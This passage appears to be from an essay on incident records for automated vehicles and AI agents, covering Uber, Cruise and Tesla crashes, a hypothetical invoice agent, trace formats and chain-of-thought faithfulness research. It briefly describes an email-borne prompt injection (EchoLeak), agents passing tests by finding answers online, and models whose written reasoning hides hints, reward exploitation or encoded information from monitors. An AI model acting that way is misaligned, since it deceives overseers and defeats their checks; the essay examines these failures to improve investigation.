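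| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | None listed | None listed | Operator took the steering wheel |

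The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of her.

The software detected her in plenty of time but failed to recognise that she was crossing. To estimate an object's direction of travel, software needs its position at two or more moments. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so each change left it with only one position and no direction of travel. It then relied on a "goal", the usual behaviour of that type of object. A vehicle or a bicycle in a lane would normally travel along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

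Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It was not designed to account for jaywalking, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

Uber had also designed the software to delay emergency braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or for a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected one, it waited for a second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. The software didn't alert the operator when the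 pause began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during the pause. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

Someone who watched only the road-facing video would have learned none of this. In the video, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact, shoes first, as if stepping out of the darkness. But the NTSB warned that the recording probably didn't match what the operator could have seen, because investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car reported seeing a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the test likely overstates how far away the operator could have noticed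 the woman. Even so, the operator had a clear line of sight to her from at least the time the car first detected her, 350 feet away.

The difference would matter to a court. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 170 feet to stop from 45 mph. The car was about 125 feet away two seconds before impact, so the video would suggest that no human could have stopped in time. An attentive driver could easily have stopped from 350 feet.

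Another camera, facing the operator, showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, the last time from six seconds until one second before impact. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

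The two videos alone would have shown investigators an inattentive operator and a pedestrian who appeared late. That explanation would have seemed plausible and complete, leaving them little reason to ask about tracking history or suppressed braking. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, treat jaywalking as a possible goal, and stop suppressing braking in an emergency.

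According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, investigators built the timeline from a playback of sensor and vehicle data that Uber supplied at their request. They could check Uber's figures for the car's motion against the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which kept 8 to 15 seconds of their own data. Those modules did not record what Uber's software had detected, so Uber was the only source for the classifications.

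### The Cruise collision

Unlike the software in Tempe, which never recognised a pedestrian, the Cruise robotaxi's software in San Francisco in 2023 recognised one and then lost track of her. According to Koopman's timeline, it had tracked her for about 35 seconds when the human-driven car in the next lane hit her. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be clear of the lane by the time it arrived.

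The software's predicted paths for the car and the pedestrian were also consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the car hit her. The software did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it made no allowance for where she might end up. An investigator who had only the world model would see a pedestrian and a car, both correctly placed, and would miss this failure.

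The robotaxi's software stopped tracking the woman reliably two seconds before the car struck her, and detected her only intermittently after that. Besides delaying the braking, this led the software to misclassify the collision. It judged the type of collision partly from where it had last tracked nearby objects, and just before contact the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar. The software therefore misjudged her position and registered a side impact, which led the car to pull over.

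The recorded data show that the car stopped dragging her because of wheel slip, not because it had detected her. About 3.8 seconds after impact, the left front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later the software registered the slip as a fault in the car's ability to move, and the car slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after impact. Without that fault, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. This is a good reason to record why a car acted as well as what it did, since someone with only the full video could take the stop as evidence that the perception system had worked.

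Cruise's first accounts did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, partly because the first recordings did not show it. The robotaxi sent a three-second clip within seconds and a 14-second clip about three minutes later, but both ended before the pullover. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the full 45-second recording from nine cameras became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. At 3:45 a.m., without the full video, one engineer told colleagues that data on the car's direction and path suggested it had moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath.

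Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. The car had stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Staff kept giving reporters the line well into the afternoon, by which time senior members of the team knew that the car had moved again, and did not remove it from their talking points until 13 October.

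NHTSA had asked Cruise for information that the video could not provide. Before their meeting on 3 October, it requested the path the software had predicted for the pedestrian, and asked whether the system or a remote assistant could tell that she was trapped. The written report Cruise submitted that afternoon left out the dragging. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the omission and would pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the defect was in a collision-detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should stay still.

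Outsiders still can't check all of this. As the legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out, Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The public copy of the engineering analysis is also heavily redacted. Koopman notes that the redactions cover even the direction the pedestrian was moving when the first car hit her, which anyone judging the software's predictions would want to know.

### Benavides v. Tesla

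In Benavides v. Tesla, the full recording took years to reach the people who needed it, compared with a few hours for Cruise's. On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had pulled over in Key Largo, Florida, according to *Paint It Black* (Kushner 2026). A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

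Within about three minutes of the crash, the Tesla packed its sensor video, event-recorder data and other streams into a "snapshot" file, sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted the local copy, according to Electrek's account of the trial transcript. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that this was standard practice at the time. But when the survivor and Benavides's family sued, Tesla said it didn't have the data, Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

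A deleted file's contents usually remain in storage until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs therefore hired Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer, to recover data from the Autopilot computer, and a hacker known as greentheonly to decode it. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that the team obtained the original unit from the Florida Highway Patrol. The hacker had warned the lawyers not to simply switch it on, and testified that he would advise doing so "if I wanted to destroy evidence". Working from a forensic copy, he found the collision data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot almost immediately after the crash. Tesla later said in court that it did have the data.

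Koopman speculated in *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that the plaintiffs' expert had used a small memory card inside the car's main computer. He said the card can hold data going back to the day of purchase, in a proprietary format that is painful to extract. Electrek's account points instead to the Autopilot computer.

The recovered data showed that the system had registered the pedestrians in the moments before impact. The plaintiffs' side used the data to make a video reconstruction of what the car had detected as it approached, so that jurors could see the detections instead of hearing an expert describe a data file. The reconstruction could establish that the system had registered people, but it could not by itself settle how a driver-assistance system should respond to them when a human is supposed to be watching the road.

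In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In July 2026, while the case was on appeal, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Their main arguments concern innovation and a statutory cap. The recovered data would be just as informative if Tesla won.

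### How much to keep

A recorder for an automated vehicle should timestamp all four layers with the same clock. It should also keep the software version, map and settings in use, because a reader who didn't know about Uber's one-second pause could make little sense of the entry at 1.2 seconds. When a person supervises the machine, the recorder should also film that person and log every alert they received and every control they used.

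Past crashes are the easiest guide to how much time before an event to record. In Tempe, the software did all its detecting and classifying of the pedestrian in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and it had begun tracking her 30 seconds before that. The seven seconds of images in the draft UN rules would have covered the Tempe case but missed the San Francisco pedestrian entering the crosswalk. A minute of raw data seems a reasonable minimum for city driving. On the assumptions above, this takes about 1.5 GB with compressed video or 120 GB with uncompressed video, so a maker might keep the full minute compressed and only the last ten seconds uncompressed.

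Raw recording should continue until the vehicle has stopped and a person has confirmed that it may move. In San Francisco, a recorder that stopped seven seconds after impact would have captured most of the dragging but missed the last 1.8 seconds before the robotaxi came to rest.

The other three layers are small enough to keep for the whole trip, and so is low-resolution video of a supervising operator. A minute of video from the Tempe crash would have shown the operator looking down just before impact. Only the longer recording showed that she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, which is much better evidence of how Uber supervised its staff.

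Keeping whole trips also makes the recorder less dependent on a trigger such as airbag deployment. The Volvo's airbags didn't deploy in Tempe, although the collision killed someone. The software's own alarms could also serve as triggers, since Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and Cruise's predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before. But these alarms fail when the software doesn't detect the person at all.

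Some newer driving systems use a single neural network that turns camera images into a planned path without producing a readable list of objects, so a recorder has no explicit world model to save. It would have to keep the network's exact inputs, outputs and version, and investigators would have to rerun the network to work out what it had responded to. A maker could also train the network to report the objects it detects as an additional output, but someone would then have to show that this report reflects what the network actually uses to steer.

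Robots that work near people need the same four layers but probably a longer window. A care robot might knock over someone who had been standing beside it for several minutes, and the important error could have occurred when its software stopped tracking her. If the recorder kept only a minute of raw data, it might miss that moment. An investigator could still use the world model, recorded for the whole visit, to find when she disappeared from the robot's list of objects, but might not be able to tell why without images.

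## Recording what a software agent saw and did

Apart from what it learned in training, a software agent's language model has only the information about a task that the scaffold puts into its input. The scaffold therefore plays a similar role to a car's perception software, and it can lose a fraud warning much as Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian.

### An invoice the agent should not have paid

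Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent receives an email with an invoice for £18,400 in the name of Northgate Packaging, one of its suppliers. A fraudster sent the email, and the invoice lists the fraudster's bank account. The agent's instructions require it to look up every supplier in the firm's internal directory before paying. It may pay up to £20,000 without approval and can send questions to the accounts manager.

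Northgate's directory page is 9,000 characters long. It begins with contacts, payment terms and past orders, and gives no bank details to check the invoice against. A bold paragraph at character 6,200, which a colleague added the week before, warns that someone is sending fake Northgate invoices and that staff must phone the company before paying one. But to save money, the scaffold's developer set it to pass only the first 4,000 characters of any page to the model, with no notice when text is cut. The model receives what looks like an ordinary supplier page, and the agent pays the invoice.

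The firm discovers the fraud at the end of the quarter. When the accounts manager opens the directory page, she sees the warning in bold. She will probably conclude that the agent read it and paid anyway, and the payment log contains no evidence that she is wrong.

### What to save from one step

Most importantly, the recorder should save the exact input the scaffold sent to the model at the step where the agent decided to pay. Besides the instructions, the email, retrieved documents and tool results, this input may contain notes the agent saved to memory during earlier tasks. The recorder should label each part with its source, because an instruction to skip the directory check would be the firm's mistake if the firm wrote it but an attack if it came in the fraudster's email.

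The recorder should copy the text of documents and the agent's own notes at the moment the agent uses them. Saving links to documents takes less space, but documents change, and an agent may overwrite its notes. Suppose an agent makes a payment after reading a page, and a colleague adds a warning to that page the next day. A manager who opens the page three months later would see the same text as if the warning had been there before the payment.

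The recorder needs to store each tool result twice, as the tool returned it and as the scaffold delivered it to the model. In the invoice case, the directory returned 9,000 characters and the model received 4,000. An investigator with only one of these texts can't tell what was cut.

The record should also identify the model and the scaffold. The model name in a request isn't always enough, because a provider may use whichever dated version is current for a general name. The record should include the settings needed to replay the step, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The scaffold's version should include its configuration, where the 4,000-character limit would be.

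In this case, a list of the agent's permissions would show that it could have queried the invoice. Ezell and colleagues add that developers should note whether the agent gained access to each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or through an account it created itself. The record should also include any approval screen.

The recorder should keep the state of the outside system before and after the action, as well as the tool call and the other program's response. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart's contents. For a payment, the earlier state would show whether someone had already paid the invoice or put a hold on the supplier, and the later state would show which account received the money.

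Some agents divide work among several models, and each model needs its own record. If a smaller model had read all 9,000 characters and left the warning out of its summary, the main model would have received only that summary. The error would then be in the smaller model's output, and a record of the main model alone would not explain it.

These records take up little space compared with a self-driving car's. A 40-step task with an average model input of 50,000 characters per step would produce about 2 MB of text, or less if the recorder stores repeated passages only once. Forty screenshots at 0.5 MB each would add 20 MB. Privacy is a harder constraint than storage, because the recorder would copy the firm's email, its customers' details and perhaps its passwords.

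### What a person would have seen

An investigator can't determine from the model input what a human clerk would have seen. A web page, like the email in the EchoLeak case, can contain text that human readers don't notice, such as white text on a white background or a description attached to an image.

In the invoice case, by contrast, a person could have read a warning that the model never received. Truncation is only one possible cause. A scaffold that converts a page to plain text discards colour and size, so a red banner becomes an ordinary sentence. It may also drop a warning that is part of an image or that appears only after a script has run. If an agent works from screenshots and the scaffold shrinks them before sending them, small print that is legible on a monitor may be illegible in the model's copy.

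The order of the text in the underlying file can also mislead an investigator. Browsers place text according to the page's styling, so a sentence near the end of the file may appear at the top of the screen. An investigator who knew only that the warning stood at character 6,200 couldn't tell where a clerk would have found it. If the clerk's window displayed the page in order, about 2,500 characters at a time, the warning would be on the third screenful, and a clerk who looked up the phone number at the top and stopped there would have missed it too. The rendered view therefore has to include the window size and how much of the page was visible without scrolling. Without those details, a screenshot of the entire page would make the warning look harder to miss than it was.

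Many agents fetch pages without displaying them, so the recorder may have to create a rendered view to save. It can keep the page's files, including images and styling, and open them later in an ordinary browser. This takes few resources but isn't fully reliable, since some pages load part of their content from elsewhere and some websites send automated visitors a different page from the one people get. A sensible compromise would be to save the files at every step and take a real screenshot, from an ordinary employee's account, before any action that is hard to undo.

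### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for working out why an agent's action caused harm. It adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error, and groups causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the methods used to train it, its system instructions and its scaffold. They can be obscure even to the developer. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each beneficial when viewed separately, had together caused the problem. An investigator would need a log of those changes to test that explanation.

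Contextual factors are specific to the occasion. The user's request may be vague or conflict with other instructions, a tool may be unavailable or have too much access, and information may be missing, false or malicious.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

- In an observation error, it overlooks a part of the existing code and plans to write a duplicate.
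- In an understanding error, it doesn't grasp what a subscription is, so it writes no code to bill customers again each month.
- In a decision error, it builds its own form for card details although a safer ready-made one exists.
- In an execution error, it chooses a sound plan but leaves out the code for handling failures.

The framework then links 18 items of information to the causes they can help identify. Grouped by their answers, the items look like this:

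| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions, scaffold logs, system documentation, change logs, system artifacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts and outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Tool details: version, available actions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state, errors | No | Yes | No |
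| Reasoning traces, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version, settings, access to the model (mainly for reconstructing the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row seems too narrow. An investigator who says that an agent overlooked a warning has to show that the warning was in the model input, which requires the outside information as the model received it. In the invoice case, someone who had only the directory page and the payment would diagnose an observation error. The model input rules this out because it shows that the model never received the text. The cause was a system factor, because the scaffold's limit made the information inaccessible. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar fault in a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold doesn't show it all the error messages.

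The framework can only partly explain EchoLeak from public information. The system factors include Microsoft's scaffold, which neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped confidential data from being sent out, but its design isn't public. The main contextual factor was the planted email, although little is known about which wordings would have worked. The cognitive error may have been that the assistant failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or that it identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors would need different fixes. The assistant's reasoning trace might help show which one occurred, though such traces don't always reflect the process that produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues also want the change logs for Microsoft's defences and its later fix, so that outsiders can judge whether the fix was adequate.

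The framework is a proposal, and analysing one case from public advisories tests it only weakly. But it makes a practical distinction between what a developer should put in an incident report and what it should only keep. A report can contain the exact model version, the non-sensitive settings and a redacted log, while the developer keeps the full log in case investigators ask for it. Some evidence is available only from the user, such as account settings or the permissions the user granted, so an investigation may also depend on the user's cooperation.

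### What researchers have found in agents' logs

Researchers who test agents face the same difficulty, because a benchmark usually reports only whether an agent passed or failed each task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from such tests and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. They argue that a score without its log is weak evidence of what an agent can do or how safely it does it.

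In some of their examples, the results alone would mislead an incident investigator just as badly. One agent may fail a coding task because of a small syntax error while another fails by deleting an entire branch of the project, and both get the same mark. Agents also passed tasks by finding the answers in online blogs or in a project's later history. Other failures came from the agent's surroundings, but someone who saw only the results would have blamed the model. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some tests, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10 percent.

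Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. One of the test's measures counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. From the logs, they found that this measure had understated leading agents' performance by nearly 50 percent because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks. They also found failures that the scores had hidden and that could be serious in real use.

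The study divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, each of which may add instructions, and these sometimes conflict. Kirgis and colleagues note that this can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They were describing tests, where researchers control most of the set-up. Reconstruction is likely to be harder in a firm that buys its model from one company and its scaffold from another, because each may hold only part of the input. The best place for the recorder is the last point before the input is sent to the model, and the contract with the provider should specify whether the provider adds anything after that.

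### How current trace formats compare

Most developers already collect some kind of trace. Its format and the options they switch on determine whether it contains the evidence an investigator needs.

**OpenTelemetry** is an open-source project that standardises the monitoring data software produces. It calls the record of one operation, such as a model call, a span. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires each span to include the names of the operation and the model's provider. It recommends also including the temperature, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the name of the model that answered, which it keeps separate from the name of the model requested. For instance, "gpt-4-0613" might answer a request for "gpt-4".

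OpenTelemetry has fields for system instructions, messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls, but logging software should leave them empty unless the developer opts in. It gives sensible reasons for this: sensitive data, storage costs and the need to control who can read the content. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it suggests storing the content separately under its own access controls and putting a reference in the trace. That would suit an incident recorder well, especially since the content upload should run even for calls that the monitoring system does not sample. But the document had yet to define a common format for the reference.

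OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, ID and version. It has no field for recording an agent's permissions when a developer creates it, and the conventions for running a tool have no field for approvals. A developer can add custom fields, but another firm's software may not be able to interpret them.

The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 reorganised the chat history and replaced the field that names the provider, 1.38 added tool definitions and call details, and 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the vendor TrueFoundry, reported that as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release there. A trace that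 may be read years later should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

Inspect is an open-source framework for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its log records the messages sent to the model, the settings, outputs, tool calls and score, along with the code revision and software packages in use. It also records approvals and, if Inspect shortens a tool's result, can include the result's size before and after. Those sizes would have revealed the fault in the invoice case almost at once. Inspect is built for tests, so a firm would have to adapt it to record live work.

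Research agents often write simpler trajectory files. SWE-agent, a programming agent, lists the model's response, the action and the resulting observation for each step. Kirgis and colleagues report that leaderboards such as SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish similar logs alongside their scores. These files are easy to read in order, which helps non-specialists. But an agent in a sealed test environment seldom needs a manager's approval or changes anyone's bank balance, so the formats include little detail about either.

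**IETF drafts.** The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the technical standards of the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, which lapses after six months unless someone renews it, so a draft may have no backing beyond its author. Several now deal with agents:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a level of trust. These would record that a payment went through but not the text that led to it. Version 01 dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The IETF listed the March version as an individual submission by Sharif, without the backing of any IETF group.
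- The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) concerns records of whole agent conversations. A working copy from XOR sorts their contents into messages, tools, reasoning and events, and keeps fields specific to each vendor. This is closer to what an investigator needs. The February version was due to expire on 29 August 2026.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, argue that an audit must capture authorisation as something that changes over time and follow it from one system to the next. If the wholesaler had raised its agent's limit from £10,000 to £20,000 that morning, a record of the current limit alone would hide the fact. The September version by Kuehlewind and Birkholz expires on 11 March 2027.

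**ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard for logging by AI systems of every kind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on until February 2026, says a log can include inputs, outputs, decisions, errors, snapshots of the system's condition and the surrounding circumstances. It gives screenshots as an example of a free-form entry, so a log could include the rendered view. Each entry can have a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and an indication of severity.

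The draft requires developers to choose which events to log according to risk and to explain their criteria in the technical documentation. This is flexible, but a developer who saw no risk in shortening web pages would have no reason to log it. The invoice agent also raised no error and received no unusual input that might have triggered an entry. ISO/IEC concedes in the introduction that people can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good argument for keeping complete inputs. The standard reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026 but wasn't finalised as of 5 June, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

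The following table compares the formats with what the invoice case requires. The last column shows what a log can include under the general provisions of the ISO/IEC draft.

| What the record needs | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 | Inspect | ISO/IEC 24970 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | Optional, off by default | Yes | Inputs, including those from users |
| Retrieved documents | An ID and relevance score; text only in the optional messages | Inside the messages | Data from stored or external sources |
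| Tool results as the model received them | Optional, inside the messages | Yes, with the size of any cut | No separate item |
| Model version and settings | Yes, mostly recommended | Yes | Model state, in snapshots |
| Scaffold version | Agent version, where available | Code revision and packages | No separate item |
| Permissions and approvals | No field for creating an agent or running a tool | Approvals | Human overrides |
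| The action | Tool name recommended, arguments optional | Yes | Decisions and outputs |
| Outside system, before and after | No field for running a tool | Commands and file operations in the test environment | Surrounding circumstances |
| Rendered view | Only images sent to the model, if messages are on | Only images sent to the model | Screenshots |

### Two records of the same payment

Suppose the wholesaler had kept its payment log and an OpenTelemetry trace with the default settings. The trace would show a call to the directory and then a call to the payment system, with the times, the model's name and no errors. It would look as if the agent had checked properly and then ignored the result.

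Even with this weak record, an expert who had the token counts and the page's length at the time might notice that text was missing, but would not know which part. English text averages roughly four characters to a token, so the full page would have added about 2,250 tokens to the next model input, and the shortened one only about 1,000.

Switching on only some of the optional fields could make the trace more misleading. OpenTelemetry defines a tool's result as what the tool returned, here all 9,000 characters. If the firm saved that result but not the model's input messages, the trace would show the fraud warning just before the payment, and almost any reader would take this as proof that the model had received the warning.

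A log can show less than the model received, because OpenTelemetry allows logging software to shorten messages. If a logged message stops at character 4,000, the model may have received only that much, or it may have received the whole message and the logger cut it. A recorder should therefore store complete texts. If it has to shorten one, it should note the original length and which program cut it.

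| Question | Payment log and default trace | Sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent pay? | £18,400 to the account on the invoice | The same, with the tool call and the ledger before and after |
| Was the warning on the page that day? | Unknown | Yes, at character 6,200 of the saved copy |
| Did the model receive it? | Unknown, though it looks likely | No, the input ends at character 4,000 of the page |
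| Did the model have any sign that text was missing? | Unknown | No, the scaffold added no notice |
| What removed the text? | Unknown | The scaffold's limit, in the saved configuration |
| Where would a clerk have seen the warning? | Unknown | In bold on the third screenful |
| Could the agent have asked someone? | Unknown | Yes, it had a tool for questions to the accounts manager |
| Did a person approve the payment? | Unknown | No, it was under the £20,000 limit |

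The sufficient record moves attention from the model to the people who set the limit and let the agent pay without knowing whether it had read the whole page. It doesn't fully excuse the model, because a cautious clerk might have phoned Northgate about an £18,400 invoice even without a warning, and the agent could have asked the manager.

The wholesaler could also check whether the same thing had happened before. For rare and harmful actions, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search designed to miss as few cases as possible, since people can discard the false alarms by hand. The firm could list every payment that followed a shortened directory page and have someone read what the scaffold had removed.

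## How far a model's written reasoning shows why it acted

Suppose the wholesaler's record also includes the agent's reasoning trace for the Northgate payment, and one line reads: "The directory page shows an established supplier and no warnings, so I can pay." The accounts manager may take this as a lie or an admission of carelessness until she checks the model input and finds that the warning never reached it. But she can't tell from the input whether the directory page was the model's reason for paying. The model might have paid because the invoice resembled earlier ones, and mentioned the directory only because its instructions required a check.

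### How the text comes about

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs a fixed sequence of calculations, called a forward pass, on the input and everything it has written so far. Developers train reasoning models to write a long reasoning trace before answering, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, later passes can use it, so the model can solve problems that take too many steps for a single pass. The calculations inside each pass aren't written down, and a reward for correct answers doesn't require the trace to describe them accurately.

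Non-experts can easily miss this because the text reads like a person thinking aloud. It is written in the first person, includes hesitations and corrections, and comes before the action, when a person would have nothing to excuse yet. Researchers often read it that way too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that, of 1,000 recent papers that used such text, known as chain of thought (CoT), 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

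Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people follow these traces. They took traces for simple arithmetic problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Eighty English speakers with degrees then had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal changed the later one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In one problem about a man running sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It changed when the model's earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was removed, although a reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentioned the distance.

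The model could do without the sentence that repeated the distance, perhaps because the distance was also in the original question. The test also covers only how one sentence affects another, which is a narrower question than why an agent acted. Still, a juror who reads a trace line by line to find where the agent went wrong has to make the same kind of judgement.

### Experiments with hints

To check whether a trace gives the real cause of an answer, researchers need cases where they know the cause. They usually create one by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint towards an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

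In 2025 tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned only 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned 39 percent (Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the exploitation less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the type of hint. When the hint presented an option as the model's own earlier answer, models acknowledged it only 35.5 percent of the time. The overall rate also depended on how cases were classified, with three methods giving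 results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. An expert witness therefore couldn't apply a rate measured on one model to another, or treat any of these rates as exact.

The trace is still much more informative than the reply the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. Anyone who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the hints' influence. In 11.8 percent of cases, the models mentioned the hint in neither the trace nor the answer.

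*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can leave out a hint and still give a correct, if incomplete, account. When the researchers generated more traces for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose sharply, but it barely rose for hints in metadata. They acknowledge that they would need more controlled experiments to rule out other explanations. If they are right, a recorded trace is one sample of what the model might have written, and further runs may reveal a reason it omitted.

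*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a hint can affect what a model does without appearing in its written reasoning. As a model writes, it repeatedly chooses which point to raise next, and a hint can influence each choice. In the invoice case, a familiar logo might lead the model to list reasons to pay and leave out the reasons to phone Northgate. Every sentence in the trace could be true and sensible, and a reader looking for a logical error wouldn't find one.

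Asking the agent afterwards why it acted doesn't solve the problem. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers gave a model a made-up reason to omit something a user would expect by planting it in the model's reasoning trace. One such reason was that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title says, the planted text affected the output, but the models did not disclose it.

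Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a trace can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it. Hint experiments look for this.
- The model needs to write the text in order to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering parts of the trace and checking whether performance falls as expected.
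- The model encodes information in its choice of words. If so, paraphrasing the trace should make its answers worse.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The hints in these experiments are mostly so simple that a model can use them without writing anything about them. The AI evaluation group METR tried harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in an email exchange. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so the models couldn't realistically guess them.

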